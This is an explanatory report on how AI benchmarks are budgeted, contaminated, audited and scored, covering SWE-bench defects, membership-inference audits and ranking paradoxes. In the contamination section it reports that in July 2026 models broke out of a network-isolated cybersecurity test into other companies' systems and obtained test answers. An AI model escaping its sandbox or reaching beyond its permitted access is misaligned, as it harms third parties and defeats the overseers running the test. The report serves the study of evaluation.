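| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from ten short runs in place of one long run |
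|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |

Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, but the effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically clear only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models kept finding new correct answers for about a dozen submissions. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, because a model that is told each wrong guess is wrong would soon get those right by elimination.

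The last column shows gains at the full budget. With a smaller budget, one long run can be better than ten short ones, since each short run may end before it makes useful progress. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench this took between 5 and 10 million tokens, and on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it happened only close to the cap. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath. A budget of "10 million tokens per item" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how a model may divide them.

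McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness and no elaborate search methods, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what more computing can achieve. They also warn that newer models may have trained on the public FrontierMath problems, and that the language model that ended repetitive runs may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

### Ways to set or report a budget

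They mainly recommend publishing the whole curve. A reader with a budget of only 100,000 tokens can then look up the result at that budget, and someone comparing M with N can see where their curves cross. But the curve has to end at some budget, and on the hacking exercises even 50 million tokens was too early to stop. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, meaning that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget again. It also points out that nobody knows the best way to use a very large budget, which may differ between fields.

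The low end of such a curve may not show how a model would perform on a small budget, because it comes from runs with a large one, and a model that knew it had only 100,000 tokens might have worked differently. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they told their agent after every step how many tokens it had left. The share of runs that hit the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, although the success rate did not change significantly. R³-Bench also found large differences in how well models divide a limited budget between problems.

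A fixed ceiling on cost is simpler. The ARC contests limit how much compute entries may use. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, and Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. A ceiling rewards efficient methods and keeps rich entrants from buying a better score. Somebody still has to choose the amount, though, and the converter study shows that a ceiling just below what a model needs can be badly misleading. Prices also change. If tokens become ten times cheaper, a $2 limit allows ten times as much work, and the same model can score higher.

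RE-Bench gives the model as much time as a person gets. This is easy to understand and suits questions about replacing or assisting people. But the ranking in its own results changed between two hours and eight, so the evaluator must still decide how long is fair. An AI agent can also run many copies at once, and ten copies working for an hour might count as one hour or as ten. Matching costs is no easier, because the human cost depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid the people who tested its ARC-AGI-3 games about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

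Other evaluators plot accuracy against cost and leave the trade-off to the reader. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued early for controlling costs when testing agents, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) marks the Pareto frontier on its plots. An agent is on this frontier if no other agent beats it on accuracy or cost without doing worse on the other. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also connects each model's points at different levels of reasoning effort into a rough curve.

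An agent can be on the frontier and still not be worth buying. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $1 per task and agent B solves 80% at $5. A buyer who sends a random quarter of the tasks to A and the rest to B gets 75% solved at an average of $4. An agent that solves 65% at $4 would be on the frontier, since A is less accurate and B costs more, but the mixture solves more tasks for the same money. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore draws straight lines between the best agents and counts every point on those lines as achievable.

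These plots can look more precise than they are. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed 58,197 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Of the 35 steps from one agent on a frontier to the next, 27 were too small to distinguish from chance. Reported costs differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from estimates based on standard token prices. An error of that size could easily move an agent on or off the frontier.

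### The harness as part of the budget

A harness affects how much a model can do with its tokens, so it belongs in the budget too. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort, both in its plain harness and with OpenAI's memory features. The table shows the score and total cost at three of those levels.

| Reasoning effort | Plain harness | With memory features |
|---|---|---|
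| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the memory features, Astra did far better at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest setting in the plain harness, and it cost less. At these three levels, more reasoning also made the whole test cheaper, probably because a model that thinks longer about each move wastes fewer moves. Limiting reasoning to save money would therefore have lowered the score and increased the cost.

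In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the plain harness and 100% with the memory features, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mixing scores from the two harnesses can distort the trend. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, and the scores for OpenAI's models rise from 7.78% in July, in the plain harness, to 99.95% in September, with the memory features. In the plain harness alone, the three successive models scored 7.8%, 62.7% and 70.3%. That is still a very large improvement, but the benchmark looks much further from saturated.

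The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which harness is fair. OpenAI argued that it trains and deploys its models to keep their private reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under unnatural conditions. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for everyone, without company-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. Both arguments have some merit. An identical harness removes one advantage that a developer could buy, but it still hurts some models more than others, just as the cap of 1 million tokens hurt N but not M.

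The dispute is partly about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Building a harness for one model is a form of elicitation, and so is providing better instructions or extra tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs, and Astra built a different set of tools for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no such tools.

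Simple feedback can matter even more than tools. Li and colleagues asked their local agent to choose settings for a converter's controller in a single submission, and 3 of 160 runs succeeded. When the agent could see a simulation of each proposal and revise it, 15 of 16 runs succeeded.

### Budgets for different purposes

An evaluator who wants to set an upper limit on a model's danger needs a large budget, many attempts and the strongest harness available. Telling the model whether it has succeeded is also realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback less realistic for open-ended expert questions, where nobody may be able to tell at once whether an answer is right. Even a test with a very large budget gives only a lower bound if scores are still rising when it ends, as they were for all ten models on the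 hacking exercises. Epoch AI adds that a capability that now takes an impractical number of tokens may soon become practical as prices fall. Small budgets are also useful here because they show what an attacker with little money could do.

When comparing models, equal conditions matter more than strong elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same procedure and the same wide range of budgets for every model. If one developer tunes its harness for months and another does not, a comparison of their best scores partly measures the tuning. If the models' curves of score against budget cross, which model is better depends on the budget, and the evaluator should report where the order changes.

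A forecast of everyday use should match the conditions users will face, which are often much less generous. Most people ask once and have no grader to tell them which of ten answers is correct. The best score from many submissions is therefore the wrong measure, particularly on a benchmark like HealthBench, where later answers were often worse.

A company choosing an agent can also save most of the cost of testing. Srinivasan tried successive halving, which runs all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the rest of the money on the others. On SWE-bench, this met his target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task, assuming that the cost of each task was known beforehand. Li and colleagues suggest that a company check whether its budget cap is too tight by running a few of its own tasks at two budgets and comparing the success rates.

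## Keeping test answers out of training and out of reach

If the budget includes web access, a model may use it to look up the answers. Some coding tests have made this easier by including the program's later history, which contains the human programmer's fix. Answers can also reach a model before the test, through its training data. In both cases, the score may reflect what the model has seen instead of what it can work out, and the score alone doesn't show which.

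### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the defence that each kind gets past.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Defence that fails | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, word for word or reworded | None, if the items stay private | Keeping items private, or removing copies from the training data |
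| Derivative | The source that the item came from | Keeping the items private | Checking where the material came from, or writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Checking the sources, which are older than the outcome | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar items | Writing new items after training ended | Changing the surface of the items but not the skill they need |
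| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Every defence that concerns training data | Isolating the test and reading the transcripts |

Paraphrased test items count as direct contamination, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented them too. They are as harmful as exact copies. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level, and the usual search for matching word sequences did not detect the items.

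A private test of clinical genetics can suffer from derivative contamination if its questions are based on published case reports, because a model may have read the reports even if nobody has ever leaked a question. Temporal contamination can occur when a question gives the evidence available in 2020 and asks which gene causes a disease. A model whose training data runs to 2025 may remember the later discovery instead of working out the answer from the evidence.

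Distributional contamination is harder to define, because practising on similar tasks is also how people learn. Developers deliberately train models on text that resembles benchmark tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how to score training documents by their similarity to benchmark items and keep only the top tenth of the text. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without using the claimed capability. They suggest that evaluators choose beforehand changes that should not affect the score, such as new names and numbers, and report results on both the original and the changed items. If a model does much worse on the changed items, it probably relied on the familiar pattern.

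Acquired contamination depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's builders can't rule it out for later users. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the system being tested obeys. Cutting off the network usually helps, but it failed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into other companies' systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. OpenAI's first account and a later independent investigation disagree about whether the models reached an answer key through the break-in, but they agree that the models also got answers another way. Some of the transcripts had been altered, so reading them would not have been enough.

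Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents to see how much evaluators disclose. About half were evaluation papers, and the rest came from AI developers and other organisations. None addressed all five kinds. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the exact rates for each kind are unreliable.

### How auditors look for leaks

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. The search left out the reference answers, so it could have missed a training text that revealed only an answer. It also covered only these new tasks, and a language model is trained on far more text than that. Outsiders usually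 can't run such a search. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) points out that they have no access to the training data and that most developers publish no figures on overlap.

Builders can make searching easier with a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters that they put in every benchmark file. Developers can then discard any document that contains it, and a model that can recite the string has probably seen the files. This only works if developers check for the string and people who copy the items copy the string too. It also can't protect items that were public before they became part of a benchmark.

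Membership inference looks for traces of training in the model's behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it has seen before. However, some text is easy to predict anyway, so a single item proves very little. Newer methods combine weak evidence from a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them:

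- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has certainly not seen, and tests whether the model finds the suspect items easier to predict.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** is for cases where no such unseen items exist. A second model writes imitations of the suspect text to compare it with.
- **CoDeC** shows the model another item from the same benchmark first. This usually helps with unfamiliar material but not with memorised material. The contamination score is the share of items on which the extra example makes the model less confident.

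The three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, across 25 models. That figure may overstate how well they work. One test covered three sizes of OLMo 2 and six sets of questions, for a total of 18 cases. OLMo 2's developers disclose its training data, and they had trained it on one of the six sets. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 cases, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 13 and CoDeC in 9. Declaring every case clean would have been right in 15.

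Another option is to compare a model's scores on old items and on new ones of the same kind, as researchers have done with GSM8K's school mathematics problems. METR similarly reports results with and without its public tasks. The comparison requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it measures how much the leak affects the score. But a lower score on the new items may only mean they are harder. A model that has trained on thousands of similar problems may also do equally well on both sets, so the comparison can miss distributional contamination.

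Even proof of a leak doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. According to *The Contamination Paradox*, the effect can be large or almost zero, depending on how much the model can memorise and how much memorising the test helps it during training.

### Invalid and underpowered audits

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite the figure of 201 correct outcomes and ask whether an auditor can predict such failures in advance. They start with any score that tends to differ between items a model has seen and items it hasn't. Its efficacy is

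e = |average for seen items − average for clean items| / standard deviation for clean items.

Suppose a share α of a benchmark's m items has leaked. The average over the whole benchmark then shifts by αe standard deviations, while chance typically shifts it by about 1/√m. For an audit to catch the leak 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the first shift must be about 2.49 times the second. The smallest share it can reliably detect is therefore

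α_min ≈ 2.49 / (e√m).

The table applies this formula to three benchmarks.

| Efficacy of the score | GPQA-Diamond (198 items) | SWE-bench Verified (500 items) | GSM8K (1,319 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 56% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 11% | 7% |

With a score of efficacy 0.5, the audit would probably fail to detect a leak of a fifth of GPQA-Diamond. Detecting a leaked share half as large takes four times as many items.

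These figures are optimistic because they assume the auditor knows the average for clean items exactly and the scores follow a bell curve. Shihab and colleagues tested the formula in nine experimental set-ups, using the number of items it predicted would give an 80% chance of detection. The actual chance ranged from 1% to 74%. Simulating the whole audit beforehand worked better, giving a 79% to 92% chance in eight set-ups and correctly making no recommendation in the ninth.

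How well an audit detects contamination also depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues added reading questions to a small model's training data, four copies of each, and compared the model with an otherwise identical one trained without them. The standardised difference between the two was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. When only the answers were added, it was −0.01, so the audit did not distinguish the contaminated model from the clean one.

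An audit that finds no leak may be underpowered, meaning it would probably have missed a leak large enough to matter. An audit is invalid if the suspect and clean items differ in some way other than whether the model trained on them, because it may report that difference as a leak. A larger sample fixes the first problem but worsens the second, because it makes the false alarm look more certain.

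Zarzecki and colleagues found that both methods can fail. LLM Dataset Inference needs clean items of the same kind as the suspect ones, so they used each benchmark's test questions as the clean set for its training questions. For two benchmarks, the method wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions, probably because the two sets differed in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because it had too little data. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents per set, and in 23 when the second model was trained on nearly all the available text.

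Shihab and colleagues recommend a simple check for invalid audits. A classifier that sees only the items' text should not be able to tell the suspect items from the clean ones. Their own first six set-ups failed this check badly. For most commercial models, an outsider can't start such an audit because nobody outside the company knows which items the model has seen. A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless it also gives the smallest leak the audit could have detected.

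### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported and a programmer fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers. In August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models.

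By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. In one case, a programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three even though the task described only one.

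OpenAI also looked for leaks by having GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their reference fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code changes for a task when given only its ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the precise condition that a fix had added. GPT-5 had been given the reference fixes and could have passed on hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples, but not the number of tasks that each model had memorized.

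Leaked answers matter more when a task is vague. One task came from Django, a popular web framework, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. A good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably fail, but GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. A leak can decide the result on a task like this, but it helps a strong model little on a clear task, which the model would probably have solved anyway.

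GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If two models each solved 95% of the 418 tasks without known defects, and one also passed 31 defective tasks because it had memorized the fixes, they would score 79.4% and 85.6%. That 6.2-point gap is slightly larger than the field's progress in the previous six months, even though the two models are equally good at programming. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of its 31 solutions. Still, memorization affects comparisons more as models improve, because fewer of the tasks without known defects are left to separate them.

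OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its checks had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because too many of the tasks were defective. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

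The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%. The score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which faults a model runs into. Broken tasks may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from larger budgets on this benchmark.

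### Private, fresh and generated tests

OpenAI now favours original tests that experts write in private, such as its own GDPval. Private items are the best protection against direct contamination, but outsiders can't inspect them. Anyone can read SWE-bench Verified's tasks and tests, whereas only the owner of a private benchmark could have found the same faults. An independent body could inspect the items in confidence, but this would add to the cost of tests that are already expensive. Keeping items private also doesn't protect against the other four kinds of contamination.

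A model can't have read the answers to fresh items if they were written after its training ended, about matters that were still unresolved then. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, though, so scores from different years are no longer comparable. Running the same models on both sets would link them, but Costa's calculations showed that a precise link needs far more models than evaluators usually have. Fresh items are also expensive to write, and once published they can leak like any others.

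A program can generate variants with much less work, for example by changing the names and numbers in a word problem. This makes memorised answers useless and gives an almost unlimited supply of items. But a model can still learn the template, and a small change can make a problem harder by accident. Generation also works best for problems that follow a formula, such as addition, and nobody has a simple method for producing new software faults or research questions.

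Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, keep the old test and change how the model answers it. They noticed that when a model has memorised a question, its answers nearly always follow the same path, even when the software chooses tokens partly at random. Whenever an answer returns to this path, their method lowers the probability of the next memorised token to that of the second most likely one.

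Researchers check such methods by comparing a contaminated model with a clean version of the same model. They usually compare average scores, which can mislead. If a method leaves the success rate 20 points too high on half the questions and pushes it 20 points too low on the other half, the averages match even though the rate is wrong on every question. Hou and colleagues therefore compare the models question by question, and found that earlier methods worked less well than reported. Their own method did best, but nobody can check it this way on a commercial model that has no clean version.

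### Training every model before the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) accepts that developers will train on tasks like those in the test, and proposes giving every model the same practice. The researchers compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, and both gaps fell to about half a point.

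Memorised test items probably don't explain the original gaps. Newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks, which score a model by the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, the newer models had a clear advantage, so they seem to have been better at the format.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks:

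1. Take a benchmark that has separate training questions, and set some of them aside for validation.
2. Train each model on the rest for five passes, at three different learning rates.
3. Keep the version that does best on the validation questions.
4. Give that version the test, and rank the models by their scores.

They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single factor also accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, which suggests that some of the apparent differences in what models are good at came from unequal practice.

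This procedure measures a model's potential, or how well it can do after training for a task. That is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work. Someone who uses a model without further training needs the ordinary score, because the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K was real for them. The shared training data for that test included about 600,000 mathematics problems, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format.

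The results also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. In their alternative, the model first learns the format from a single example with an answer. It then practises on the test questions without the answers, treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. The choice of example changed the score by less than a point.

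Wang and Heckel used it to compare a base model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. These versions led by 27 points on average in the published results, but most of that lead disappeared after the shared practice. One that had learned from a much stronger model stayed ahead. Models did almost as well on a half of the test that they hadn't practised on, which suggests that they weren't just memorising answers.

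Shared practice before the test could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that today's benchmarks have no equilibrium, meaning that some developer could always gain by changing strategy alone. With shared practice, under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

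Many benchmarks have no training questions to use for shared practice, and some companies don't easily let outsiders train their models. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on fairly small open models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Shared practice evens out familiarity with a kind of task but doesn't erase test answers that a model has already memorised, so it needs to be combined with some protection against direct leaks.

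### Why a hidden test can still saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied why benchmarks stop separating the best models. They collected the top five scores on each of 60 benchmarks and calculated

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference,

S = e^(−R²).

S is near 1 when the top scores are too close to tell apart. It was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

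That count depends heavily on the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a test with n items had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the top scores on a 500-item test range from 78% to 81%. Using √n gives an S of 0.94, or "very high" saturation, while using n gives 0.25, or "low". Across the 60 benchmarks, switching between √n and n left the order much the same but moved more than four-fifths of them into a different category.

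The study found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public and private test data. It concludes that expert curation helps a benchmark last and that hiding the test data doesn't, but the evidence for both claims is thin. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large effect. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, even among benchmarks of similar age. But the crowdsourced ones were older on the whole, and the study warns that age may explain part of the difference.

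In a joint analysis of all the factors, a benchmark's age and number of items had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and benchmarks with more items were less saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S, but larger tests can also detect smaller differences.

Hiding test data could be worth doing even if it did nothing to prevent saturation, because saturation and contamination are different outcomes. A benchmark can saturate simply because the best models have all learned the task. Contamination makes a score misleading about what a model can do, and it can widen the gap between models' scores. In the invented test, most of N's lead over M on the long items came from the leaked ones, so the leak made the test look better at distinguishing the two models.

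GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using its developer's memory features. It can't have done so by memorising the games, because ARC Prize had never made them public.

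## Turning several measurements into one score

Even with clean items and a fixed budget, an evaluator must still choose how to score the results. If a model gets three tries at an item and succeeds twice, the item could count as solved, two-thirds solved or failed, and each option suits some users. The evaluator faces a similar choice when combining several tests into one ranking, where a theorem limits what any rule can achieve.

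### One success or every success

If a model succeeds on any one try with probability p, and its tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the chance that all of them do. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the two quickly move apart.

| Tries (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 70% | 97.3% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
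| pass^k | 70% | 34.3% | 16.8% | 2.8% |

Pass@k suits someone who can tell which try worked, such as a programmer with good tests, while pass^k suits a bank whose agent handles the same request thousands of times with nobody checking. The testing company Artificial Analysis mostly reports the success rate on a single try, averaged over repeats, but it uses pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which agents answer questions by running Python code.

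Evaluators don't know p exactly, so they estimate both metrics from a number of runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Those runs contain 120 different groups of three, of which one has only failures and 35 have only successes. The estimates are then 119/120 = 99.2% for pass@3 and 35/120 = 29.2% for pass^3. Putting 0.7 straight into the formulas gives 97.3% and 34.3%, but on average this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

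A single-try average can also hide how a model fails. One model might solve each item 70% of the time, while another always solves the same 70% of the items and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 70%. The first has a pass@5 (at least one success in five tries) of 99.8% and a pass^5 (success on all five tries) of 16.8%, while the second has 70% on both.

### Partial credit and wrong answers

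Long tasks raise the same problem within a single answer. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion, and gives the average share of criteria met as a secondary figure. If a model met each of 13 criteria with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in 25% of attempts. At 95% it would do so in 51%. A sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score can come from quite ordinary progress on the parts. (Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same attempts, which makes the all-or-nothing score higher than this calculation suggests.)

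Which score to use depends on how useful a partly correct result is. A list of 13 sales leads with one bad entry is still useful, but a tax return with one wrong number may not be.

AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out office work across simulated apps, mixes the two approaches. An agent's score for a task is the share of objectives it completes, but the score drops to zero if the agent breaks a "guardrail", a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. An agent that completes nine of ten objectives and breaks a guardrail therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing, although many firms would much prefer the agent that does nothing.

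Most question-and-answer tests likewise give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention earns nothing. A guess with a probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 point, guessing pays above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3 points, above 75%.

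The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and skips 40. The first leads by 60 to 50 on accuracy, but the second leads by 40 to 20 if each mistake loses a point. They tie when the penalty is a third of a point. A hospital and a quiz team could reasonably choose penalties on opposite sides of that value.

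AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions, has a net score of this kind, but the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number, doesn't use it. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations (confident wrong answers) a separate 5%, so the component with the larger weight still rewards guessing.

### Averages, ratios and hidden weights

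Combining scores from two tests can be awkward. Suppose model A scores 20% on the first test and 50% on the second, while model B scores 40% and 25%. An evaluator might divide every score by one model's score on the same test before averaging, so that a test with large numbers doesn't dominate.

| | First test | Second test | Plain average | Average ratio to A | Average ratio to B | Geometric mean |
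|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 50 | 35 | 1 | 1.25 | 31.6 |
| Model B | 40 | 25 | 32.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 31.6 |

With A as the reference, B scores 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% better. Using B as the reference instead makes A look 25% better, because doubling a ratio of 1 adds 1 while halving it subtracts only 0.5.

The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, removes this effect. It gives A and B the same score whichever model is the reference. But it treats a doubling on one test as making up for a halving on another, however high or low the scores are. Going from 1% to 2% then counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, and a single score of zero makes the whole result zero.

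Counting failures instead of successes can change a ranking based on geometric means. Model A fails 80% of the items on the first test and 50% on the second, while model B fails 60% and 75%. Their success rates have the same geometric mean, 31.6%, but their failure rates have geometric means of 63.2% for A and 67.1% for B, which puts A ahead. Plain averages put A ahead either way, but they assume that a percentage point is worth the same on both tests. If the first test deserves more than five-ninths of the weight, B leads.

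Another option is to divide each score by the best score on that test. A and B then tie at 0.75. If a specialist model is added that solves all of the second test and almost none of the first, A drops to 0.5 and B only to 0.625, so B is ahead even though neither model has changed.

A fixed range avoids this. AA-Briefcase, the largest knowledge-work test in the Artificial Analysis index, produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits results to that range. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index.

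The range then acts as a hidden weight. The test counts for 15% of the index, so with a range of 2,000 Elo points, a difference of 133 Elo points changes the index by one point. With a range of 1,000, the same difference would change the index by two points, even though the official weight would still be 15%. In general, a test's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. If all models score between 88% and 90% on a test with a weight of 10%, it can separate them by at most 0.2 index points, while a test with a weight of 5% and scores from 20% to 80% can separate them by up to 3.

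### How a third model can reverse a ranking

Using only the order of the models on each test makes the problem of scales disappear. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, describe HELM, the large collection of language tests, as ranking models in this way. HELM uses the mean win rate, which is how often a model ranks above a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task. ("Task" here means a whole test with many items.)

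Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Then model C is added, and it finishes last on those three tasks and behind B but ahead of A on the other two.

| | Order on three tasks | Order on two tasks | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C enters | A, B | B, A | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| After C enters | A, B, C | B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

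B beats C on all five tasks and A on two, for an average win rate of 0.7. A beats each of the others on three, so its average stays at 0.6. Adding C, clearly the worst of the three models, has put B in first place even though A still beats B on most tasks, so a company that wanted B to lead could enter C itself.

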